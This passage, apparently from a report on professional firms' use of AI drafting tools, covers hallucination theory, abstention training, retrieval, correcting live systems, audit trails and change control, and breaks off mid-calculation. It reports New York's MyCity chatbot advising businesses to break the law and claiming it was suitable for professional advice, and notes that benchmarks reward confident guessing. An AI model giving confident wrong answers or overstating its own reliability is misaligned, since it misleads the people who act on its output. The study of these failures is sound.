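Hallucinations also come from facts that barely appeared in the model's original training data, and correcting the tax threshold would not affect those hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate for such facts. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

Their example is birthdays. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so a model either saw it or has to guess. Many texts mention Einstein's birthday, but a less famous person's may appear once, in an obituary. If many birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, there are probably many others that don't appear at all. The share that appears once is therefore a useful estimate of how often the model will face a question it has never seen answered. In simplified form, the result is

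**error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ**

E is the number of possible wrong answers, 364 for a birthday. N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training data. With a billion examples, 20% of them seen once, the middle terms subtract about one percentage point, so a well-calibrated model would be wrong at least 19% of the time.

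The proof assumes that:

- the facts follow no pattern, and every possible answer is equally likely in advance;
- each question has one correct answer, and "I don't know" does not count as an error;
- the training text contains no errors;
- users ask the same mix of questions that appeared in training.

Errors in the training text, or questions unlike those in training, would probably raise the real error rate. The assumption that facts follow no pattern matters more to a professional firm. It fits client reference numbers and perhaps the dates of obscure judgments, but a legal rule often follows from other rules, so a model may be able to infer one it has never seen. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of the theorem, which also assumes that statements missing from the training data are all about equally likely to be true.

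The formula is also of little use for a firm's own training set. With 16,000 examples, the number that Kaplan and colleagues used, the third term alone subtracts 74 percentage points. The lower limit therefore falls below zero and excludes nothing unless roughly three quarters or more of the facts appear only once. Even if every fact appeared once, the limit would be no more than about 26%. The theorem describes what happens when developers fit a model to an enormous body of text, before any firm fine-tunes it.

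### A model can abstain

The minimum applies to base models, which have had only that original training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could look up a fixed list of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums and output "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is not calibrated to ordinary text, so the theorem does not apply to it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* similarly states that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

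Developers fine-tune models partly to reduce hallucinations, but the tests they compete on still reward guessing. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

The researchers propose telling the model in each question how sure it has to be. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. At a required confidence of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. An answer with a 70% chance of being right would earn 0.7 points on average under ordinary scoring, but here it would lose two:

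**0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0**

When a test penalises wrong answers heavily enough, an unsure model scores better by abstaining than by guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue for changing the main tests that developers compete on, because if developers only added a few separate hallucination tests, the main ones would still reward guessing. An accountancy firm could use the same scoring when it compares products.

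Fine-tuning can teach abstention directly. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half known and half unknown facts and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. For every 100 questions, the results work out as follows:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
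|---|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, but right answers also fell by about seven. The gain lasted when training continued, while the model that had learned the facts became less accurate. This is a good trade-off for a firm that reviews drafts before release, because a reviewer can spot a gap much more easily than a plausible wrong figure.

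The method still left 22 wrong answers, and it was tested only on short factual questions with a single model. It also requires the firm to find out which facts its model lacks, which took Gekhman and colleagues 170 runs of the model per fact. To apply the method to whole letters, someone would first have to work out how to compare each statement with the facts the model has learned.

### What fine-tuning does improve

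Fine-tuning most clearly improves format. In the main experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, the model learned how to answer within two passes through the data, before it had learned many new facts. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples raised the share of responses that another model preferred to a reference answer from about 39% to 50%. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier work in which 1,000 well-chosen examples produced a competitive assistant. A firm that wants letters in its house style and tone may therefore need only a modest set of approved letters.

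Fine-tuning can also help a model use knowledge it already has. Gekhman and colleagues compared training on facts that the model always got right with training on facts it got right only sometimes. On new questions about facts of the second kind, accuracy was 60% after training on the first set and 70% after training on the second, a gain that came from choosing better examples rather than adding facts.

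Developers have also used further training to reduce common misconceptions, as Kalai and colleagues note, but training doesn't automatically have the intended effect. Even though the model had trained on short answers, the software answers that Porwal and colleagues collected were almost twice as long as the reference answers, which gives a reviewer more to check.

### Retrieval for facts that change

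With retrieval, the accountancy firm would replace one page of its tax guidance. The next time someone asks about registration, the system gives the model the page with the £95,000 threshold. The parameters stay the same, so the change cannot damage the answer about cancelling a registration. The page can also list the old threshold with its dates, for questions about earlier tax years. A reviewer can compare the letter with the page, and if the new page is wrong, the firm can restore the old one in a minute.

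Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), lists retrieval and tool use among the effective measures. But none of the studies discussed here compares retrieval with fine-tuning on the same professional task, so they do not show how many errors a firm would avoid by choosing one over the other.

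Das and colleagues found that legal research systems that use retrieval still make many errors. For the tax question, the search might miss the right page because the client wrote "sales" instead of "turnover", and even with the right page, the model might compare £88,000 with the threshold incorrectly. If the search finds nothing useful, the model still tends to guess because its training rewarded guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe.

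The timing of retrieval also matters. Gekhman and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on examples that a model wrote with retrieval was less factual than one fine-tuned on examples written without it, probably because the retrieved text introduced facts that the model did not have. A firm that copies its guidance into a training set may therefore get the side effects of fine-tuning without the benefits of looking up facts when the model answers.

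The two methods can also work together. The accountancy firm could keep thresholds and dates in documents that its staff update, and fine-tune the model to use them. The training examples would show the model quoting the threshold from the page it receives, applying the right tax year and declining to answer when no page covers the question. The model would not need to memorise figures that a later budget might change.

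## What stays exposed when a live system is corrected afterwards?

Ex post correction means changing a system already in use, by fine-tuning or other means, after someone has found its errors. Suppose the accountancy firm replaces its outdated tax guidance today. Tomorrow's letters should give the £95,000 threshold, but clients who received letters last week still have the £80,000 figure, and some may have acted on it. The firm has to deal with those earlier letters separately.

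After a live system releases an error, someone has to notice it. The firm then finds the cause, changes the system, tests the change and tells the people who received the wrong output. A delay or mistake at any of these steps leaves clients exposed for longer.

### Seventy-five wrong letters

Suppose that a firm's system sends 500 letters a day without review and that 1% of them are wrong. Nobody notices for ten days, and the fix takes another five. The number of wrong letters released before the fix is

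**letters a day × error rate × (days to notice + days to fix) = 500 × 0.01 × (10 + 5) = 75**

If the fix removes 80% of the errors, the system still releases one wrong letter a day. After another 75 days, it will have released as many wrong letters since the fix as it did before.

| What the firm does | Wrong letters released before the fix |
|---|---|
| Notices after 10 days, fixes in 5 | 75 |
| Notices after 10 days, fixes in 2 | 60 |
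| Notices after 5 days, fixes in 5 | 50 |
| Notices after 10 days, stops the system at once | 50 |

Stopping the system until someone understands the fault prevents 25 wrong letters but delays 2,475 correct ones, so firms are tempted to leave a faulty system running.

Reviewing drafts before release would reduce the damage, partly by revealing the fault sooner. A reviewer who catches 70% of faulty drafts would almost certainly find one on the first day. If the fix then took five more days, the system would produce 30 faulty drafts in total and the firm would release nine of them.

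### Who reports an error?

Without expert review before release, the firm may depend on clients to report errors, and few people do. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites research in which only 1–3% of users gave feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If each client who receives a wrong letter has a 2% chance of reporting it, the first report will come, on average, after 50 wrong letters. At five wrong letters a day, that takes ten days, or 20 if the chance is 1%.

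In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for signs that users had noticed a problem in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. AI models labelled the conversations and found failures in 63% of them. The user gave no sign that anything was wrong in 79% of the failures, and the problem was clearly visible from the conversation in only 12%. Some users had accepted a confident wrong answer, while others had left the conversation.

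These figures probably overstate how often users fail to notice. In most of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never responded to the answer. In longer conversations, the share of failures without any sign fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so this doesn't show whether people now notice more.

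*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least skilled users of AI, meaning that the user gave no sign that something had gone wrong, compared with 22.1% among the most skilled. If professional clients are similar, a firm will hear about errors more often from a company's in-house lawyer than from a shopkeeper, and its list of known errors will mostly come from the lawyer's questions.

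### Finding the cause and testing the fix

A wrong threshold in a letter could come from an outdated page, a failed search or the model itself, and each needs a different fix. The cause is particularly hard to find if the error appears only sometimes. A technician who repeats the client's question and gets the right answer may conclude that the problem has gone away.

A fix can also be too narrow. In January 2026, after the Guardian reported misleading AI summaries about liver tests, Google removed the summaries from searches such as "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* reports that searches for "lft reference range", where "lft" stands for liver function test, could still produce one. When the reworded searches were checked several hours after the Guardian published this finding,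 they produced no summaries either.

Firms may want to test a correction with another model, but that model can miss a real improvement. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without users' feedback. Feedback made the model more likely to fix the problem the user had raised. But when only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge often did not recognise the fix and tended to reward changes of style instead. A firm that relied on such a judge might reject a correction that works.

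### Errors missing from the correction data

Corrections are based on errors that people noticed. Suppose four of the five wrong letters each day contain an invented court decision and the fifth omits a deadline. Clients' opponents look up the decisions and complain, but nobody notices the missing deadlines. The firm collects 20 complaints, all about invented decisions, and changes the system so that it can cite only decisions in a database.

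The firm then tests the new version on the 20 cases behind the complaints and finds no invented decisions. From this test, the fix appears to have removed 100% of the errors, but it has removed only 80%. The complaints stop, but the system still omits a deadline from one letter a day.

If the firm fine-tunes the model on these complaints, the training data will contain no examples of missing deadlines, and a test built from the same complaints probably wouldn't reveal any damage to other answers.

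Collecting corrections from expert reviewers instead of clients does not solve this problem, because errors that reviewers miss enter the training data as approved text. Training on that data can lead reviewers to approve more of the model's output without making the output more correct. In the experiment with doctors' inboxes, 15 of the 20 physicians did not flag the reply that missed a child's ketoacidosis. If a clinic had fine-tuned a model on the replies these physicians sent, most of the examples for that case would have taught the model the same mistake.

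To find unnoticed errors, the firm has to check letters that nobody complained about, preferably by comparing a random sample with the clients' files. The rarer the errors, the more letters it has to check. If one letter in 500 is wrong, a reviewer would have to check about 1,500 letters, or three days' output, for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, assuming she recognised every error she saw.

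### New York left its chatbot online

Two American public services that give legal information show different approaches to correction. Both systems answer the public directly, without a review gate.

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. On 29 March 2024, The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that its answers said employers could take workers' tips and landlords could discriminate by source of income. Both are generally illegal in the city.

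Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems but kept the chatbot online. The city added a more prominent warning against using the answers as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

A New York City spokesperson told Engadget that user feedback would help the city improve its business chatbot (*NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024). But the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that in July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and left only 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative.

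The city's technology office calculated a negative feedback rate of about 2.25% by dividing negative ratings by all responses. The Comptroller objected that this treats everyone who did not rate an answer as satisfied, and noted that 71% of the ratings were negative. Neither figure measures the error rate, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating and misled users may not know they were misled.

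The office also claimed more than 95% accuracy. When the auditors calculated accuracy over all questions asked, instead of only those recorded with responses, the figures for August 2025 fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%. These figures still rely on the office's own grading of the answers.

The auditors found that some faults remained after the city's fixes. When they asked how far from the property line a restaurant could leave its trash, the chatbot responded that it had no information. When they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. Small changes in word order or capitalization could also change the response. The auditors noted that such inconsistency might particularly affect people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

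The city had improved some answers and apparently narrowed the questions the chatbot would take, but in March 2025 it also expanded the chatbot to cover general city services. The chatbot stayed online until a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and chose to remove it to save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, about 22 months after the first report of illegal advice. A notice directed visitors to the city's main website, but that would not help a restaurant owner who had already taken a share of her staff's tips and never returned to the page.

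### Alaska spent more than a year testing

The Alaska court system's chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), answers questions about probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's property. The project was planned for three months but took well over 15 months, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). The court system released AVA in January 2026.

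During testing, AVA, a system built by the company LawDroid, answered a question about legal help by suggesting contacting the alumni of a law school in Alaska, although Alaska has no law school. The team had written 91 test questions, and staff recorded and assessed AVA's answer to each one, according to Court Leader’s Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. LawDroid then adjusted the system, and they repeated the process.

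Reviewing all the answers by hand took so long that the team cut the list to 16 questions, according to NBC, or 15, according to the podcast. AVA had previously got some of these wrong, so the short list is useful for checking whether old errors have returned, but it is weak evidence about errors nobody has seen. Even if the 16 questions were a random sample of what people ask and AVA answered them all correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 17%. Correct answers to 91 random questions would have lowered that bound to about 3%.

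Testing led the court to correct AVA's answers and reduce its ambitions for the tool. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, had wanted AVA to replicate the help that staff give people, but lost confidence that a chatbot could do so. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page states that AVA answers only from the court's webpages and cannot advise users on what to do in their case. Each answer links to the pages it is based on.

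The court is still correcting AVA. It keeps a transcript of every question and answer, and may ask an outside organisation to audit the transcripts. Auditing a random sample could reveal errors that users did not report. But the court asks users not to enter their names, so it probably has no easy way to warn someone who received a wrong answer.

AVA has no comparable accuracy figure, and New York's chatbot covered far more subjects, so these cases do not prove that Alaska's system makes fewer mistakes than New York's did. But staff in Alaska found the invented law school before the public could use the service, while in New York journalists found wrong answers after the chatbot had been available for months.

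### Harm that a better model cannot undo

Suppose the shopkeeper's letter says that she must give six months' notice, but the lease requires nine. If her solicitor finds the error while at least nine months remain, a phone call can put it right. If the deadline has passed, she has lost the right to leave and may owe rent for years, even if her solicitor's insurer compensates her.

A lawyer can often withdraw or correct a filed brief, but the other side may already have spent days answering it, and the correction may come too late to save the case. In *Flycatcher*, the client lost by default after its lawyer repeatedly submitted filings with invented citations. In medicine, a patient may already have taken a drug by the time the system is corrected, and the correction cannot undo that.

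*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses the term "no effective repair" for failures in which people cannot undo an action, correct the outcome or get a meaningful remedy. According to the paper, such failures are likely to become harder to reverse as AI systems take more actions on their own. For example, a solicitor has time to correct a notice that an AI system only drafts, but may not if the system also serves it on the landlord.

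The harm a firm can prevent often depends on when it tells past recipients. In the example with 500 letters a day, suppose that every client acts on a letter a week after receiving it. If the firm stops the system and warns clients on the day it discovers the fault, 15 of the 50 with wrong letters will already have acted. If it leaves the system running and warns no one until the fix is ready, 40 will have acted. A firm should therefore warn clients as soon as it knows enough to do so, without waiting for a better model.

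To warn affected clients, the firm has to know who received a wrong letter. A fault in one tax threshold is easy to trace, because the firm can search its letters for "£80,000". If some letters omit a deadline, staff may have to recheck all 5,000 letters from the first ten days to find the 50 wrong ones. The firm could warn all 5,000 clients instead, but most would worry for nothing, and some might ignore the next warning. Recipients may also need more than one correction, as Deloitte's client did.

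### When correcting afterwards is reasonable

Every firm needs some way to correct errors after release, because even a good review beforehand misses some. Relying on later correction instead of checking before release is reasonable when errors come to light quickly, recipients are easy to reach, and they can undo what they did with little trouble or expense. For instance, if a firm's assistant gives a client the wrong opening hours, the firm can correct the information the same day, and the client has wasted one journey at most.

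Correcting a system while it stays in use is also reasonable when a professional will check its drafts anyway. If a law firm's AI research assistant often puts dates in the wrong format, the firm can keep using it while someone fixes the fault, because the lawyers review each memo before relying on it.

The case is less clear when people would otherwise have no help. Someone handling a relative's estate without a lawyer may be better off with AVA's links to the court's guidance than with nothing, even if a few answers are wrong. Marz nevertheless thought AVA needed a higher standard than the court's other technology projects, which it could release early and improve later, because people who acted on a wrong answer could seriously harm themselves, their families or the estate. A solicitor advising on a break clause has less reason to rely on later corrections, because she can read the lease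 before she sends the letter.

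## What must an audit be able to reconstruct, and how does that shape the workflow?

Suppose that two years after the solicitor's letter, the landlord is disputing the shopkeeper's notice, and the shopkeeper's new lawyer asks the firm how it arrived at its advice. The solicitor has left and the firm has replaced its drafting system, so the firm can answer only from its audit trail, the record of how it produced, checked and released an output. The trail is good enough if an outsider, such as a regulator, a judge, an insurer or a lawyer from another office, can reconstruct those steps from it without asking anyone who was there.

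### The record of one letter

Suppose the lease lets the shopkeeper leave on 24 June 2027 if she gives six months' notice and has paid all her rent. The AI draft gave the deadline for notice as 24 January 2027, a month too late, and omitted the condition about rent. The solicitor corrected both before the letter went out. A complete record would have 11 entries:

| Entry | What the firm keeps for this letter | What it lets an outsider find out |
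|---|---|---|
| Request | The solicitor's exact question | Whether she asked about the right problem |
| Source documents | The lease and every passage the search returned, as they stood that day | Whether the search missed anything |
| Instructions | The firm's standing instructions to the model, and its settings | Whether an instruction to be brief explains the omission |
| Model and version | The provider's exact version name and any fine-tuning | Which other letters may have the same fault |
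| Draft | The full text, including the wrong date | What the model got wrong |
| Edits | The new date and the added sentence about rent | What the review changed |
| Reviewer | The solicitor's name and role | Who approved the letter, and whether she had the authority |
| Checks performed | The passage she relied on for each check | Whether she compared the letter with the lease |
| Decision | Approved after correction | Whether she rejected an earlier draft |
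| Times | Drafted 9.15, opened 9.20, approved 9.52, sent 10.01 | Whether approval came before release |
| Released text | The letter as sent, and the address | What the client read |

An outsider can also use this record to find the cause of a mistake, which the final letter alone would not reveal. Suppose the letter had gone out with the January date. If the search never returned the break clause, the search failed. If the model had the clause and miscounted, the model made the error and the solicitor missed it. If the draft had the right date and the letter had the wrong one, the solicitor introduced the error.

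The accounts of the Illinois, *Flycatcher* and Deloitte cases all have gaps of this kind.

The record must also be hard to change once a dispute begins. One method uses a hash function, H, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. The system includes the previous fingerprint each time it calculates a new one:

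**fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)**

If someone rewrites the draft a year later, its fingerprint and all the later ones stop matching. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the firm should send the latest fingerprint each day to someone outside the firm. Matching fingerprints show that nobody has altered the entries since then, but not that the entries were true when the system stored them.

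### Why running the request again is not enough

A firm that stores only the request may be unable to reconstruct the original answer, because running the request again may produce a different one. Shoeibi and colleagues list inconsistent answers to a repeated request as a type of hallucination and link them to the way the models work.

Most systems choose each word fragment partly at random. The program converts the model's scores into probabilities with this formula:

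**probability of a fragment = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ total of e^(score ÷ T) for all fragments**

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that "December" scores two points higher than "January" and no other month is a plausible choice. At T = 1, the program writes "December" 88% of the time and "January" 12% of the time. If the logged draft contains "January", a single rerun will probably produce "December" instead.

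Even if a rerun has a 99.5% chance of matching the original letter at each of its 900 fragments, it has only about a 1% chance of reproducing the whole letter.

At a temperature close to zero, the program always picks the fragment with the highest score, but the results can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the last digits. A provider's servers may add in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling. When two fragments have nearly equal scores, rounding can determine which one is picked, and the rest of the letter may then differ.

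Providers also update their models, sometimes under the same product name, and eventually retire old versions. The legal database changes too, so a search today may return a judgment that did not exist when the solicitor wrote to her client.

Reruns are still useful for estimating how often the model would write the same thing, since the log only shows what it wrote on one occasion. If the firm has the original passages, instructions and model version, it can run the request 100 times. If "January" appears in 12 of the drafts, other clients may have received the same mistake.

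Neither explains why the model wrote it. A model can generate an explanation of its answer, but that explanation may not match the calculation behind the answer. In its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic promises to log every decision point and so ensure "full traceability of the clinical reasoning process". A log can record which questions the chatbot asked, what the patient answered and which rule the system applied, but it cannot guarantee an account of the reasoning inside a language model.

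### Brokerage records

American brokerage firms have some of the most detailed record-keeping duties. The current Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, requires them to keep the communications they send and receive about their business, along with "any approvals thereof", for at least three years (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*). This includes internal memos.

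FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, requires further details in records of communications with the public. Smarsh's *FINRA Rule 2210* lists the date of first use, the name of any principal who approved the communication, the date of approval and the source of any statistical table. InnReg notes that firms must also record who prepared and who reviewed correspondence, such as a letter to one client.

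Rule 17a-4 also lets firms store electronic records either in a format that nobody can overwrite or erase, or in a system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion so that they can re-create the original. The SEC expects the second option to let many firms rely on systems they already use for business.

These storage requirements protect records that the firm must keep, but the rule does not mention prompts, retrieved passages or unsent AI drafts. A prompt might count as an internal communication about the firm's business, though the wording is unclear. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports on a panel that the technology firm Red Oak assembled in July, made up of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers. The panel thought that neither regulator has set retention rules specific to AI,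 but that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work.

An older part of Rule 17a-4, covering reports that firms use to look for unusual activity in customer accounts, deals with a problem much like rerunning a model. If a firm has changed its computer system in the past 18 months and can no longer reproduce a report in its original format, it must supply a record explaining each relevant change. If it cannot reproduce the report at all, it must supply the parameters it used. The passage applies only to those reports, but it would also be a sensible rule for AI drafts. The firm must also keep each version of its supervisory manual, including any procedures for the review gate, until three years after it stops using that version.

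FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) comes closest to describing an AI audit trail. It suggests storing logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which model version a firm used and when, and having people review outputs. But it lists these as practices firms "may want to consider", so it does not create a new duty to keep every prompt.

A firm would still be unwise to ignore the suggestion. According to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a New York conference that FINRA looks at whether firms update their models properly and whether the outputs are accurate. He also wants particular people at each firm to be accountable for the results. A firm without version records would find it hard to show that it meets these expectations.

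### Audit files, the EU AI Act and Utah

The American auditing standard AS 1215 already requires a file from which an experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement can understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did and reviewed the work, and when. The firm must keep it for seven years. The international standard, ISA 230, has a similar documentation requirement, and under it firms should ordinarily keep files for at least five years.

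Neither standard requires auditors to keep everything. Under ISA 230, they need not keep superseded drafts or notes of preliminary thinking, so a team could correct an AI-drafted memo, discard the faulty draft and still have an adequate file. But AS 1215 requires the file to include information the auditor has identified that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant matter, so auditors might have to keep some AI drafts.

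In June 2025, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, published guidance that uses an example of an AI tool to explain what audit firms should document. The guidance adds no requirements to the auditing standards. In a review published at the same time, the regulator found that the six largest firms generally did not measure how their automated tools affected audit quality. An audit file can meet the documentation standard even if the firm does not know how many AI errors its reviewers miss.

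Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 and will not cover most tools for drafting client letters.

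Six months would be too short a time to keep the records for the shopkeeper's letter in any case. Her notice might fail more than a year after she received the advice, and a client in England normally has six years to sue for negligence. No rule requires English solicitors to keep the 11 entries, but the SRA requires firms to keep records showing that they comply with its rules.

In its contract with Utah, Doctronic promises to log every decision point, but the contract does not list the fields to log, require the model version or set a retention period. The company must send the state monthly counts and rates of agreement with physicians, and redacted excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases. The contract also exempts the AI from a state telehealth duty to produce a medical record and make it available to each patient. Privacy law still applies, but the contract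 gives more detail about what the state will receive than about what a patient could use to challenge a prescription renewal.

| Source of the duty | What the firm must keep | Minimum period | Are prompts and model versions named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Business communications and approvals | 3 years | No |
| FINRA's oversight report | Suggests prompt and output logs | None | Yes, as suggestions |
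| AS 1215 | Audit work, evidence, conclusions and reviewers | 7 years | No |
| ISA 230 | Much the same | Ordinarily 5 years | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | 6 months, once in force | Not specifically |
| Utah's contract with Doctronic | Every decision point | None stated | No |

### Why a fine-tuned model needs new tests

Change control means rules for testing, approving and recording a change to a system before anyone uses it. A model's version number links its test results to its outputs. If a firm tested one version but used another to produce the letters it sent, the test results may not apply to those letters.

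Fine-tuning creates a new version even if the product's name stays the same, because it can change answers to questions that were not in the training data. Suppose the accountancy firm fine-tunes its model on the new tax thresholds and gives both versions the same 400 test questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 362 | 14 |
| **Old version wrong** | 18 | 6 |

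Accuracy rises from 94% to 95%, but 14 answers that used to be right are now wrong. A firm that looked only at the totals would miss these errors and probably approve the change. If several of these errors concern filing deadlines, the new version could do more harm than the old one. The net gain is also only four answers, which could be due to chance.

The firm can see the 14 lost answers only if it kept the old version's answer to each question. It should also plant some of the new errors in drafts, because reviewers may be in the habit of looking for the old version's mistakes.

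Other changes also need tests, such as new instructions, a new search method or a provider update. Replacing one page of tax guidance usually needs a smaller test than fine-tuning, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Shoeibi and colleagues recommend versioned document collections and change control to protect against outdated rules. Without a record of the collection's version, the firm would know which model generated a letter but not which threshold was in the guidance the model used.

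### Bank guidance that leaves out generative AI

For 15 years, the main American guidance on testing and changing bank models was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April 2026, so a compliance plan that still treats SR 11-7 as current is out of date. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its own version the same day (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

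The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes validating a model before its first use as the general practice. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the bank should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The scope of later changes affects when and how the bank revalidates the model. A bank that customises a vendor's model should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments.

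That advice would suit a fine-tuned drafting model well, but the guidance excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. The Federal Reserve still expects each bank to use its own risk management to choose suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, though regulators can act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

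In April, the OCC said that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Banks can consult a voluntary Treasury framework, which *AI In The Crosshairs* (Young, 2026) describes as a general federal AI risk framework adapted for financial services. Going by these sources, a bank that fine-tunes a model to draft client letters has plenty of advice about changing the model, but its supervisors have not written model-risk guidance for that purpose.

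### Agreeing on the test before the change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more specific method for AI in medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan when it asks the FDA to authorise the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will retrain and test the model, and assesses the risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one, as long as it follows the plan.

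Suppose a device looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the updated model still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed test set. If it finds only 93%, the manufacturer can't release the update under the plan. Using the model to look for tumours would probably need a new application.

The advantage is that the manufacturer agrees on the pass mark before it sees the result. A team that has spent three months on an update has a strong reason to decide afterwards that 93% is close enough. The EU AI Act treats high-risk systems that keep learning in use similarly. Changes that the provider defined in advance and included in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

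A professional firm could use the same method, although the FDA does not review software for drafting legal or tax letters. Before its annual tax update, the accountancy firm could list the thresholds it will change, choose the 400 test questions and name the partner who will approve the update. It could also decide that the update fails if any answer about a filing deadline changes from right to wrong. If the update fails, the firm would either keep using the old version with a warning beside the affected thresholds or stop using it for questions about them.

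Doctronic's agreement includes some change control, such as a requirement that the company keep its testing systems separate from the live service. But the company also promises to feed clinical outcomes into the AI's training and to update its safety settings regularly, and the agreement does not restart the count of 250 or 1,000 patients after such a change. Physicians could therefore finish a phase of reviews that covered several versions of the system, with only a few cases from the newest.

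### What this changes in daily work

A drafting firm should first choose a fixed version of the model it uses. Many providers offer access through both a general product name, which may point to a newer model next month, and a dated version, which stays the same until they retire it. The firm can use the dated version, record its name with every draft and test a replacement before the retirement date. FINRA's report also recommends keeping an inventory of vendors' software, including version numbers.

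The firm should also avoid continuous retraining. Retraining on reviewers' corrections every night would produce about 250 versions in a working year. Showing that one version has an error rate below 1% takes roughly 300 checked drafts with no errors, so testing each version would take 75,000 checks, compared with 1,200 for four planned updates. The firm can collect corrections daily and train on them once a quarter. Between updates, it can handle urgent errors by changing a source document or switching off the affected task.

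The system should store drafts separately from final documents, locking the model's original and giving the solicitor a copy to edit. In an ordinary word processor, her correction replaces the wrong date, and the saved letter contains no sign of the model's error. Keeping the original goes further than ISA 230 requires, but without it the firm cannot measure the model's error rate or see what the reviewer changed.

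The system should take the name on each sign-off from the login of the person who did the check. If a paralegal looks up the citations and a solicitor judges the advice, the record should have both names. Any edit after a check should reopen that check. Otherwise someone could change the notice date after the solicitor had compared it with the lease, and the record would still show the date as checked.

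Rejected drafts belong in the record too. Suppose reviewers reject 60 of 1,000 drafts and ask the system to write new ones. If the system deletes the 60, the archive will contain 1,000 approved letters and no sign that at least 6% of the first drafts had a problem. Recording a reviewer's short reason for each rejection, such as "missing rent condition", would also help the firm choose what to fix.

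Auditors can use review times to spot approvals given too quickly for the reviewer to have read the document. A two-page letter of about 700 words takes roughly three minutes to read, so an approval after 15 seconds is a warning sign. A long review time is harder to interpret, because the solicitor may have left the letter open while doing something else. If the firm sets a minimum time, reviewers can wait for it to pass without reading the letter.

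Stored drafts also make it possible to estimate the detection rate from ordinary work. Suppose the original reviewers found faults in 30 of 500 drafts. An independent lawyer later checks all 500 against the stored sources, without seeing the original decisions. She finds 24 faulty drafts, and 18 of them are among the 30. The estimate is

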